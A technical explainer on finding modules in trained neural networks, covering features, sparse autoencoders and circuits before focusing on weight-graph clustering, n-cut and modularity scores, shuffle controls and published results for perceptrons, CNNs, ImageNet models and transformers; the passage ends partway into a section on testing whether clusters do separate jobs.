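# Finding modules and clusters in trained neural networks

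## Why look for groups of units in a trained network?

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function built from many copies of one simple part, the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, which often just replaces negative sums with zero. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are inputs to the next. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs score well on examples. This produces a working network but doesn't tell engineers what each part does.

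Different kinds of network have different parts. Convolutional networks, long the usual kind for images, slide small filters over the picture, and their natural part is the channel, which is the output of one filter at every position. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and output new tokens one at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes their two main components as multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each token's position with ordinary neurons, and attention layers, which move information between positions. Each attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. A "unit" is any single part that an analysis takes as its smallest piece, such as a neuron, a channel or an attention head.

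### From neurons to features and circuits

A typical neuron in a language model is polysemantic, meaning that it is active for several seemingly unrelated things. Listing what activates each neuron therefore mostly fails to show what the network does, so researchers look for a better unit, usually the feature.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes it in lay terms as a detector that lights up for a specific concept. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. Each input is a point in this space, with the neurons' activations as its coordinates. The further the point lies along a feature's direction, the more strongly that feature is present. The direction may run along a single neuron's axis, but training doesn't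 force it to.

Superposition is the leading explanation, at least a partial one, of why neurons are polysemantic. In superposition, a network represents more features than a layer has neurons, so the features' directions have to overlap. Take a layer with two neurons, whose activations form a plane. Two features can have perpendicular directions and not interfere with each other. A third fits if the three directions are 120 degrees apart, but each feature, when present, then also registers at minus half its strength along the other two directions. This interference does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together. However the three directions are rotated, each neuron contributes to at least two of the three features, so its activation alone is not enough to identify which one is present.

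A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to undo this overlap. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a set of such tools for Google's open Gemma 3 models, describes it in two steps. An encoder turns the activations x into a longer list of non-negative strengths, f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc), where σ sets small values to zero. A decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the learned dictionary. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the number of non-zero strengths, so that the SAE rebuilds each input from only a few dictionary entries. In the SAEs that *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used, hundreds of entries are active at once, out of ten thousand to a hundred thousand. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features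 can stand in for a step of computation.

Most people call the dictionary entries features too, but McDougall and colleagues prefer "latents", to distinguish what an SAE has learned from what the network represents. Their caution seems right, since the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that features can be useful in a classifier or a controller without showing what the original model computes.

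Features show only what a network represents. To explain a behaviour, we also need the circuit, which *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the part of the model's computation graph that is relevant to the output in question. Lindsey and colleagues traced a circuit that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, used to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for the word "capital", raised the probability of "Austin".

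The standard way to check such an explanation is ablation, which means switching off part of the network and measuring what it can no longer do. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) switch off one group to test whether a task needs it, and switch off everything else to test whether the group is enough by itself. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger intervention, setting the features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and made the model name the capitals of other states. These results are good evidence for this circuit on this prompt.

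### What unit-by-unit work costs

The number of candidate units has grown very quickly. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a leading 2023 study focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, while its 2024 successor had up to 34 million. The dictionary behind the Dallas example has 30 million features across all layers of the model. *Gemma Scope 2* offers dictionaries of 16 thousand to 1 million features at a single layer, for models of up to 27 billion parameters. At one minute per feature, a person would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work, to examine 30 million features.

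Reading labels is the easier part, though, and software now does much of it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), Patel, Zhang and Hu have a language model describe and group the 40 to 80 most influential features on a prompt for about five cents. Interactions between features are harder to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues draw them as an attribution graph, in which the nodes include the features active on one prompt and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Only about a hundred features are active at each token position, yet even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Their pruning method typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which the researchers consider too much to interpret at once.

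Graphs also take time to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can usually understand the overall picture of a graph within one to two hours, and then needs more time to validate it. Patel and colleagues still cite one to two hours for full annotation in 2026. These estimates apply when the method works, and it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. At one to two hours each, a thousand successful prompts would take one person between half a year and a year. Each graph also covers only one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by researchers from five organisations, that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general.

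Going back to neurons does not obviously make the analysis easier. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits made of MLP neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of SAE features, which is a real objection to the idea that one must first learn a dictionary of features. But the circuit for a single grammar rule, subject-verb agreement, still contained about a hundred neurons.

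In practice, researchers explain a circuit in terms of groups of features. Patel and colleagues looked at fifteen hand-annotated graphs for a small Gemma model and counted an average of 33.7 features per graph, sorted into 6.6 groups. Readers of the finished diagram see these groups, but a researcher made them at the end, by judgement, for one prompt. It would be far more useful to find groups in the network itself that hold across many prompts, and to find them before tracing anything.

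### Three properties that share a name

People who call a network modular may mean that its units form tightly connected groups, that it has groups which each do one job, or that its features lie in clusters. Each of these properties has to be measured differently.

Whether units are tightly connected depends only on the weights. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) ask how well a network divides into sets of neurons with strong links inside and weak links between, and they state that their definition ignores the data and the activations. A cluster is a set returned by an algorithm that searches for such divisions. Whether a group does one job depends on its behaviour, and ablation is the natural test. A group counts as a module only if it does an identifiable job and interacts little with the rest of the network. Nearness concerns what the features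 represent. Two features are near if their directions are similar or if they tend to be active on the same inputs, and a set of near features is a feature family.

Dense connections, close representations and a shared function may well go together sometimes, but none of them guarantees another, and they are easy to conflate. *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural representation* (2025), for example, defines a neuronal group by dense connections inside and sparse ones outside, then uses the geometry of the representations to determine which groups communicate, citing work that treats closeness as functionally meaningful.

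Strongly connected units can do different jobs. In the Dallas circuit, the Texas features feed strongly into the features that promote the word "Austin", so a method that looks only at edge strength may well put them in one cluster, even though the first set represents a state and the second raises the probability of a word. Units can also do the same job without being connected. Filan and colleagues draw edges only between neurons in adjacent layers, so two neurons in the same layer that detect the same pen stroke have no edge between them. If they also take input from different pixels and send output to different neurons, there is no evidence in the weights that they belong together.

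Nearness is also an unreliable guide to what features do, because features that are active on similar inputs can affect the output differently. Among the features active just before the model outputs "Austin", Lindsey and colleagues found one that makes "Austin" less likely. They often saw such features in late layers and suspect that these regulate the model's confidence. Arora and colleagues also often observe features that respond to similar inputs but push the output in opposite directions. They designed their grouping method to keep such pairs apart, because the features' effects would partly cancel when a researcher amplified a group containing both. Conversely, the model uses both "Texas" and "capital" to reach "Austin", though the two concepts are quite different.

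How close two features are also doesn't determine whether they are connected. Two features in the same layer can have almost the same direction but no edge between them, because at any one token position edges run from earlier layers to later ones. In arithmetic problems, Lindsey and colleagues found first-layer features for the "=" sign that directly promote simple numbers as the output, which is a strong link between two things nobody would group by similarity.

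Another problem with "one job" is that jobs vary in size. Recalling which state contains Dallas is a job, and so is answering the whole question. A claim to have found a module therefore means little unless it specifies the job and the test.

### The hope, and what would defeat it

Filan and colleagues say modular systems are attractive because one can inspect the function of each module alone and then combine the findings to understand the whole. In a task they built, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the correct answer is the last digit of their sum. Suppose a network solved this with one group of neurons that reads the left digit, another that reads the right digit, and a third that adds them. A researcher could study the left-digit group without looking at the right half of the image. After finding that two groups each report a digit and that the third adds whatever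 digits it receives, the researcher could predict the network's answer, even for pairs they had never tried.

A thousand units have 499,500 possible pairs. If the units are divided into 20 groups of 50, there are 24,500 pairs inside the groups and 190 pairs of groups, about a twentieth as many relationships to study. This reduction comes from replacing the other 475,000 pairs, those between units in different groups, with the 190 relations between whole groups, which is called coarse-graining. It works if each group affects the rest only through a small amount of information, as the left reader does if it passes on only one of ten possible digits. Formal tests are needed to determine how much error such a description may contain, and researchers disagree about whether to look for modules first at all.

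If groups depend heavily on each other, studying them separately would save no work. Suppose the group that reads the left digit encoded a 7 differently depending on the digit on the right. A description of that code would then hold only for the right-hand digits the researcher happened to use, and one would have to study all hundred combinations. Golechha and colleagues therefore treat minimal interaction as the condition for interpreting modules in isolation. Their first measurement on ordinary networks was discouraging. When they split the neurons of an image classifier into two clusters, the share of the squared weights that fell inside the clusters was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random split.

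The circuits traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku give evidence on both sides. In addition problems, separate circuits compute the last digit of the answer and its rough size, and they operate relatively independently, as one would hope. But in the Dallas example, the Dallas features promote "Austin" directly as well as through Texas, so an account of the Texas group alone leaves out part of the cause. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is the massive complexity behind even simple responses, and they suspect that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" can describe it faithfully.

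Failing to find separate groups of neurons would not show that a network has no modules, because neurons may be the wrong units to group. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that studying single neurons reveals little if the information lies along directions that mix many of them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) report in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that networks with no division of labour among their neurons often have one among subspaces, which are sets of directions in the activations.

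## How is a network split into clusters, and do the clusters beat chance?

The simplest way to look for groups of neurons is to examine the connections between them. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino made an early attempt in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2018). In that paper and two later ones, they sorted neurons into modules and related modularity to a network's error on new data. Filan and colleagues point out that none of this work tested whether trained networks are more modular than untrained ones, or than networks with the same weights shuffled. This matters because a clustering algorithm returns clusters for any network, including a random one.

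### From weights to clusters

Filan and colleagues first turn the network into a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. They do this for multi-layer perceptrons, which have only ordinary layers of neurons, and for convolutional networks. In a perceptron, every neuron, input pixel and output is a node. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. The graph leaves out biases (the constants that neurons add to their sums) and any neuron whose connections are all zero.

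In a convolutional network, the nodes are the channels of the hidden layers. One channel feeds another through a small grid of numbers, often three by three, called a kernel slice. The edge weight is the slice's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values in the grid. Filan and colleagues also tried the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares, and got similar results.

The next step is to divide the nodes into k clusters with little weight between them. Finding the best division exactly is computationally infeasible for a large graph, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem:

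1. Put the edge weights in a matrix A, and let each neuron's degree be the sum of its edge weights. With the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, the graph Laplacian is L = D − A, and its normalised form is D⁻¹L.
2. Compute the k eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and a small eigenvalue means that strongly connected neurons tend to have similar numbers.
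3. Treat each neuron's k numbers as coordinates, so that the neuron becomes a point in k-dimensional space.
4. Group the points with k-means. This algorithm places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

For example, a small network might have inputs a1 and a2 and hidden units b1 and b2, with weight 0.9 on the connections a1–b1 and a2–b2 and weight 0.1 on a1–b2 and a2–b1. Every unit then has degree 1, and the two smallest eigenvalues are 0 and 0.2. The first eigenvector has the same value for all four units. The second has one value for a1 and b1 and the negative of that value for a2 and b2. With these values as coordinates, a1 and b1 are at one point and a2 and b2 are at another, so k-means returns the clusters {a1, b1} and {a2, b2}.

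### Three scores for the same split

Filan and colleagues score a division by its normalised cut, or n-cut. For each cluster, they divide the total weight of the edges leaving it by the sum of its neurons' degrees. The n-cut is the sum of these fractions, so a lower value means better separation. In the example, each of the two clusters has a total degree of 2, and the edges leaving it have a total weight of 0.2. Each cluster therefore contributes 0.1, giving an n-cut of 0.2.

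The n-cut divided by k is easier to interpret. It is roughly the share of a cluster's connection weight that crosses its boundary. More exactly, suppose we pick a cluster at random, then pick an edge end attached to one of its neurons, with probability proportional to the edge's weight. The n-cut divided by k is the probability that this edge leads out of the cluster, which is 10% here.

The modularity score Q, which is more common in network science, takes the share of edge weight inside clusters and subtracts the share expected from the units' degrees alone:

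Q = (1/2m) Σ (A_ij − d_i d_j / 2m),

where m is the total edge weight, d_i is the degree of unit i, and the sum runs over all pairs i, j in the same cluster. In the example, 1.8 of the total weight of 2 is inside clusters, a share of 0.9. Each cluster has half of the total degree, so the expected share is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and Q is 0.4.

Researchers usually look for a split with a high Q using the Louvain algorithm or its successor, Leiden. *Structural Change and Random Graph Models in Global Oil Trade Networks* (2026), which uses Louvain to group trading countries, describes its two alternating phases. In the first, each node starts in its own cluster and moves to a neighbouring one when that raises Q. In the second, the algorithm contracts each cluster into a single node. It repeats both phases until Q stops rising. Louvain can return a cluster that is split into disconnected parts. Leiden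 prevents this by refining the clusters before contracting them.

Neither algorithm requires the number of clusters, k, to be set in advance, but both have a resolution parameter that multiplies the expected share in the formula. Higher values produce more and smaller clusters. The choice between these algorithms and spectral clustering therefore depends partly on whether k is already fixed. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) groups similar layers of language models to compress them, and uses spectral clustering rather than Leiden because the compression target determines the number of groups.

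Golechha and colleagues use another measure, C, on one weight matrix at a time. They assign the matrix's inputs and outputs to k clusters, and C is the share of the squared weights that connect an input and an output in the same cluster. Squaring gives large weights much more influence. In the example, C is 1.62/1.64, or 0.988, although only 90% of the unsquared weight is inside clusters. Golechha and colleagues chose C partly because it is differentiable, so they could train networks to increase it, and partly because they wanted large weights between clusters to count more heavily.

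### What a comparison with shuffles tests

If 12 clusters had equal total degree and were unrelated to the weights, 11/12 of each cluster's weight would cross its boundary, for an n-cut of 11. Randomly initialised perceptrons scored lower, between 10.2 and 10.4, because even random weights contain some divisions that are slightly better than others, and the algorithm looks for them.

Filan and colleagues compare each trained network with shuffled copies of itself, usually 50. For a perceptron, they randomly shuffle the weights within each layer and rerun the clustering procedure. For a convolutional network, they shuffle the edge weights between channels. Each copy has the same weights as the original in every layer, including the zeros, so any difference in n-cut must come from their arrangement. A network passes the test if its n-cut is lower than those of all 50 copies, which corresponds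 to p < 0.02.

The tiny network would fail such a test despite having two nearly separate clusters. Its two strong and two weak connections can be arranged in six ways. In two of these, the strong connections join separate pairs of units, and the best n-cut is 0.2. In the other four, both strong connections share a unit, and the best division cuts off the unit that has only weak connections, for an n-cut of about 1.05. A third of the shuffles therefore do as well as the original. In contrast, the shuffles of a network with hundreds of thousands of weights vary so little that the network can pass with an n-cut only very slightly lower than theirs.

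Shuffling also changes the units' degrees. All four units in the example start with degree 1, but in the four worse arrangements one unit has degree 1.8 and another has 0.2. So a trained network may differ from its shuffles because a few neurons have most of the weight, not only because its neurons form groups.

A positive Q is not enough to show that a network is more clustered than expected by chance, even though Q takes degrees into account. The expected share in its formula applies to a division chosen in advance, but Louvain and Leiden choose the division after seeing the edges. In the example, the best possible Q is 0.4 for two of the six arrangements and 0 for the other four, so the average over all shuffles is 0.13.

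### Perceptrons usually pass and small convolutional networks usually fail

The perceptrons in Filan and colleagues' main experiments had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and classified MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The small convolutional networks (CNNs) had three convolutional layers of 64 channels each. A larger CNN, called a VGG network, classified the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

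Filan and colleagues trained five networks in each condition and measured each before and after pruning, which removed 90% of the weights during further training. They compared plain training with three common ways to reduce overfitting. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights to the quantity that training minimises, and an L2 penalty adds the sum of their squares. The table gives the average n-cut of the trained networks, the average n-cut of their shuffles and, in brackets, the number of networks that beat all 50 shuffles. All results use k = 12.

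| Network and data | Training | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | plain | 10.02 vs 10.17 (5 of 5) | 8.88 vs 9.18 (5 of 5) |
| Perceptron, MNIST | dropout | 9.97 vs 10.30 (5 of 5) | 8.35 vs 9.25 (5 of 5) |
| Perceptron, MNIST | L1 | 9.06 vs 6.50 (0 of 5) | 10.06 vs 2.72 (0 of 5) |
| Perceptron, MNIST | L2 | 9.64 vs 9.39 (1 of 5) | 8.34 vs 8.60 (3 of 5) |
| Small CNN, MNIST | plain | 10.69 vs 10.67 (0 of 5) | 10.46 vs 10.03 (0 of 5) |
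| Small CNN, MNIST | dropout | 10.69 vs 10.70 (0 of 5) | 10.27 vs 10.07 (0 of 5) |
| Small CNN, MNIST | L1 | 10.31 vs 5.30 (0 of 5) | 9.31 vs 3.05 (0 of 5) |
| Small CNN, MNIST | L2 | 8.05 vs 10.25 (5 of 5) | 10.75 vs 9.76 (0 of 5) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | plain | 8.19 vs 3.82 (0 of 5) | 8.13 vs 3.60 (0 of 5) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout | 8.84 vs 8.28 (0 of 5) | 6.34 vs 7.98 (5 of 5) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | L1 | 5.29 vs 2.07 (0 of 5) | 4.70 vs 0.74 (0 of 5) |
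| VGG, CIFAR-10 | L2 | 8.55 vs 2.10 (0 of 5) | 8.70 vs 1.73 (0 of 5) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout and L2 | 8.36 vs 8.25 (1 of 5) | 6.14 vs 7.99 (4 of 5) |

Perceptrons trained without a penalty passed every time, with or without dropout, and the results on Fashion-MNIST were similar. Dropout widened the gap, which *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the first version of the same work, describes as surprising because dropout should encourage a neuron to spread its weight over many inputs.

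None of the networks in the table trained with an L1 penalty passed, and some were far less clusterable than their own shuffles. The tiny network suggests a possible reason. If training leaves a few large weights that all meet at the same neurons, shuffling scatters them into separate pairs, which are easy to cut apart. The shuffles' low n-cut would then come from these pairs and be weak evidence about whether the trained network has larger groups.

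Another problem is that the L2 rows for perceptrons come from selected runs. Some of these networks had an n-cut near zero, apparently because small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues reasonably felt that such values did not describe the bulk of the network, so they retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero. A very low n-cut is therefore a reason to check the sizes of the clusters.

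Small convolutional networks mostly failed the test of being more clusterable than their shuffles. Those trained with an L2 penalty were the exception before pruning, when they beat their shuffles by the largest margin in the table, but after pruning they were less clusterable than their shuffles. On Fashion-MNIST, all five L2 networks again passed before pruning, as did three of the ten trained without a penalty, but none of the twenty networks passed after pruning. The VGG networks passed reliably only with both dropout and pruning, and Filan and colleagues note that pruning is not standard practice.

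Perceptrons aren't always more clusterable than their shuffles either. The 2020 version also trained them on CIFAR-10, reduced to small grey images, and compared each with 320 shuffles at k = 4. Without dropout, only one of ten networks was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten were more clusterable than all their shuffles. These networks classified only about 42% of test images correctly, so they may not be typical of networks that have learned their task well.

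### Large image models pass by small margins

Filan and colleagues also measured six published models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used 100 shuffles for each model and started k-means from 100 random positions instead of the default 10 because the clustering was less stable. All six were more clusterable than chance, with p = 0.02 for Inception-V3 and p = 0.01 for the others. The last two columns below are the n-cut divided by 12.

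| Model | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled (mean ± standard deviation) | Weight crossing, trained | Weight crossing, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 ± 0.019 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 ± 0.043 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
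| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

ResNet-50 is roughly 60 standard deviations below its shuffles, but the difference is only half a percentage point of the weight. ResNet-18 is about two standard deviations below its shuffles, with a difference of five percentage points. The number of standard deviations depends mainly on how little the shuffles vary, so it's a poor guide to how modular a model is.

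Shuffled versions of Inception-V3 score almost as low as the trained network, so its low share doesn't show that training made it modular. Filan and colleagues attribute the low n-cut to the model's modular architecture. Engineers designed it with parallel branches, and shuffling weights between connected channels leaves these branches in place.

Depth may have a similar effect. With 12 clusters and several dozen layers, an algorithm can group neighbouring layers and cut only the connections between consecutive clusters. Shuffling weights within a layer doesn't change that layer's total weight, so this division has exactly the same n-cut before and after the shuffle.

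No perceptron passed when split into two clusters, and the same reasoning may explain why. The best way to cut a perceptron in two may be to separate its early layers from its late ones, which a shuffle can't make worse. Filan and colleagues trained ten pruned networks in each of four conditions, on both datasets with and without dropout, and compared each network with 320 shuffles. On MNIST with dropout, the average n-cut for two clusters was 0.332 for the trained networks and 0.323 for the shuffles. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, at least seven of the ten networks in every condition beat all 320 shuffles.

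### What makes a perceptron clusterable

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters arise when different parts of a network can compute different things independently. They tested this with the "halves" task, in which the network adds two digits shown side by side. They also made a version with items of clothing, whose classes are numbered 0 to 9. In the control version, both halves belong to the same class and the answer is that class's number, so the network can solve the task without combining them.

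The ten perceptrons trained on the sums beat all their shuffles before and after pruning. The ten trained on matching halves did so in 13 of 20 measurements. For pruned networks on digits, the average gap in n-cut between shuffles and trained networks was 0.72 for sums and 0.11 for matching halves. On clothing, the gaps barely differed (0.41 and 0.35), and the networks trained on sums had a higher absolute n-cut. The digit results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that any cluster processes one half of the image.

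For convolutional networks, Filan and colleagues stacked the two images in separate input channels. In this "stack" task, 4 of 10 unpruned networks passed when the answer was a sum, and none of 10 passed when the images matched. After pruning, none of the 20 passed.

Other tasks gave mixed support. One set of perceptrons took in two numbers, x and y, and had to compute 512 polynomials built from the same few terms, such as x² and x²y². A network can compute each term once and reuse it. Filan and colleagues measured 15 such networks before and after pruning, and in 28 of the 30 measurements the network had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. Both exceptions were unpruned networks with an L1 penalty. But when Filan and colleagues trained a network on a mix of digits and pictures of vertical lines that it had to count, the n-cut fell between the values for the two tasks alone. If separate regions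 of the network had specialised in the two kinds of image, the n-cut should have been lower than for either task.

Training might also produce clusters automatically, whatever the network learns. To check this, Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons on random images with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks couldn't memorise the labels, and none of the 20 pruned networks beat its shuffles. With 3,000 images, the ten networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and all ten beat their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 8.75 against 9.15. Networks therefore seem to need to learn something for the effect to appear, but what they learn need not have any structure.

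Part of the effect also comes from which connections pruning removed. Shuffling only the surviving weights, with the zeros left in place, produces more clusterable networks than shuffling all the weights. In the cases shown, the trained networks still had lower n-cuts than these stricter shuffles, so the sizes of the surviving weights matter too.

### How much weight stays inside the clusters

The clearest positive results come from pruned perceptrons trained with dropout. On MNIST with k = 10, their average n-cut was 6.69, compared with 7.42 for shuffles. All ten networks had lower n-cuts than all 320 of their shuffles, and the gap is more than 20 standard deviations. About 67% of the weight crosses cluster boundaries in the trained networks, compared with about 74% in the shuffled ones. For unpruned perceptrons trained without dropout, with k = 12, the shares are 84% and 85%.

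So training arranges the weights into groups, but most of the weight still runs between them. The 2020 version fairly described its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". A cluster with two thirds of its connection weight going outside it is a poor candidate for a module. That share isn't conclusive, though, since many small weights may carry little information.

Golechha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a modified method. They cluster the inputs and outputs of a single weight matrix, so they can't get a good score by separating early layers from late ones. With two clusters on CIFAR-10, the share C was 0.6, against 0.5 by chance, and it fell as they added clusters. They also tried grouping weights by how similarly training adjusts them, which helped a little but left the clusters highly entangled.

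In Pythia-70m, a small open language model, C was 0.601 for two clusters, almost the same as for the image classifier. With more clusters, C was close to chance. It was 0.240 for four clusters (chance is 0.250), 0.211 for five (chance is 0.200), and slightly below chance for six and eight.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The chance level of 1/k applies to a random split into equal clusters, whereas Filan and colleagues also ran the clustering algorithm on shuffled weights. Golechha and colleagues report no such comparison, so some of the difference between 0.6 and 0.5 may come from the algorithm's search for clusters alone. The figures could also be too low. The algorithm Golechha and colleagues published clusters the inputs and outputs separately and has no step that matches input clusters to output clusters. If their code also lacks this step, C could be close to 1/k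 even for a matrix with clear groups.

### Newer measurements on transformers

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, applied Filan and colleagues' method, again with k = 12, to DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. Each graph covers one MLP block and leaves out the attention layers. In the original model, the average n-cut was 0.27 lower than for shuffled weights, which means that the share of weight crossing between clusters was about two percentage points lower. This gap is somewhat larger than for plain unpruned perceptrons and smaller than for the VGG models trained on ImageNet.

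Pruning 70% of the weights raised the gap to 0.54, and pruning 90% raised it to 1.03 but lowered accuracy by about twenty points. Zhang then kept the zeros in place and shuffled only the surviving weights. The gap at 70% fell from 0.54 to 0.33, so most of the increase came from the pattern of removed connections. Zhang also searched for the smallest set of parts that reproduces the model's decisions about a class. These sets contained 15.0% of the parts in the original model and slightly more in the pruned ones, so making the weights more clusterable did not make the decisions easier to describe.

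In a whole language model, attention heads and MLP neurons read from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and add their results back to it. Because they don't connect to each other directly, the individual weights can't be used as edges between them. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, therefore calculates how well the directions that one component writes to match those that a later component reads from. If W is the writer's matrix and R the reader's, the coupling is ‖RW‖/(‖R‖‖W‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squares of a matrix's entries. For two neurons, this is the absolute cosine of the angle between the writing and reading directions.

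If the directions were random, the squared coupling would average exactly 1/d, where d is the length of the residual stream (768 in the smallest GPT-2 model). Across seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, Wang found that 70 to 89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance, compared with about 5% before training. Many of these pairs were below chance, which means that the later head reads from directions the earlier one largely avoids. Most pairs of neurons were at chance, but a small minority were strongly coupled. In the smallest GPT-2, 140,927 of about 620 million pairs had a cosine of at least 0.2, compared with 14 expected by chance.

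So many head pairs differed from chance that statistical significance was useless for choosing edges. Wang instead kept only pairs that were exceptional compared with other trained pairs of the same kind and the same distance apart. This left 1,051 of the 28,512 possible edges between the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2. The Louvain algorithm divided this graph into five clusters, each spanning at least eight of the model's twelve layers. The division was stable across ten runs from different random starts, but that doesn't show that the graph splits better than one with the same number of randomly placed edges. There is strong evidence that pairs of heads differ from chance, but it is less clear how strongly the heads form groups.

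*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports that positive modularity also appears during training in two weight matrices of BDH-GPU, a language model with an unusual architecture. Its designers think this structure comes from how the architecture spreads activity between neurons, so the result may not carry over to ordinary transformers.

### What the weights leave out

The size of a weight is partly arbitrary. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Doubling the weights and bias going into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights going out leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it changes the graph's edges and therefore the n-cut. Filan and colleagues correct for this when they train networks to be clusterable, because training could otherwise lower the n-cut by rescaling alone. Their measurements of ordinary networks use the trained weights without this correction. Wang's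 coupling avoids the rescaling problem by dividing by the size of both matrices.

Taking absolute values also discards the signs of the weights. If two neurons feed a third with weights of 0.9 and −0.9, the first activates it and the second suppresses it, but their edges in the graph are identical. Squaring the weights, as C does, has the same effect. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) uses a signed version of Q. It computes one score from the positive edges and another from the negative edges, then subtracts the second from the first. A cluster then scores well if its members mostly have positive connections with each other.

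A large weight may also have no effect on the network's output for the data it receives. Pixels at the border of an MNIST image are almost always black, with a value of zero, so the connections from them almost never affect the answer. Training therefore barely changes these weights unless it penalizes large ones. Without that penalty, they stay close to their random starting values and still count as edges at full weight.

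Building the graph from activations avoids this. *Router Prior Bias* (2026) does so for language models in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Two experts have a strong edge if the router often selects them together. The paper finds clusters with Louvain and checks them with Leiden. Such a graph reflects what the model does on actual text, but it depends on which text the researcher chooses, and experts that are active together need not exchange any information. The researcher must also decide how to weight the edges. *Router Prior Bias* uses the raw frequencies because rescaling each expert's edges to a common total would change the modularity being measured.

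All the graphs of neurons and channels depend on the choice of coordinates. Choosing other directions in the same activations would give different connection weights and perhaps different clusters. Saha and colleagues found that allowing a rotation of the activations raises modularity scores in pretrained vision models, and allowing any invertible map raises them further.

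## Do clusters of neurons do separate jobs?

A cluster counts as a module only if it does an identifiable job. Researchers mainly check this by searching for inputs that excite the cluster's neurons, or by ablating (removing) the cluster and measuring the damage. The fair comparison for both tests is a random group of the same size from the same layer, because removing any large group of neurons does some damage and neurons at different depths tend to represent different things.

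A cluster is selective if some inputs excite it much more than others. Selectivity alone is weak evidence that the cluster does a job, because the rest of the network may not use its response. For example, a cluster might be active on every picture of a cat while later layers use other neurons to recognise cats. Removing the cluster would then leave the network's accuracy on cats unchanged.

Ablating a cluster tests whether the network uses it, but a single ablation can mislead. Suppose removing cluster A ruins multiplication and barely affects addition. Multiplication may just be more fragile, so that removing almost anything would ruin it first. In a double dissociation, removing cluster A harms task A but not task B, and removing cluster B does the reverse. This is stronger evidence because a difference in fragility could explain one of these results but not both.

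### Testing clusters found from the graph

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tests the clusters that spectral clustering returns. It starts from an ideal network in which every sub-task is necessary, each group of neurons performs only one sub-task, and no two groups perform the same one. Removing a group would lower the network's accuracy, which the paper calls importance. The neurons in a group would also respond to related features of the input, which it calls coherence.

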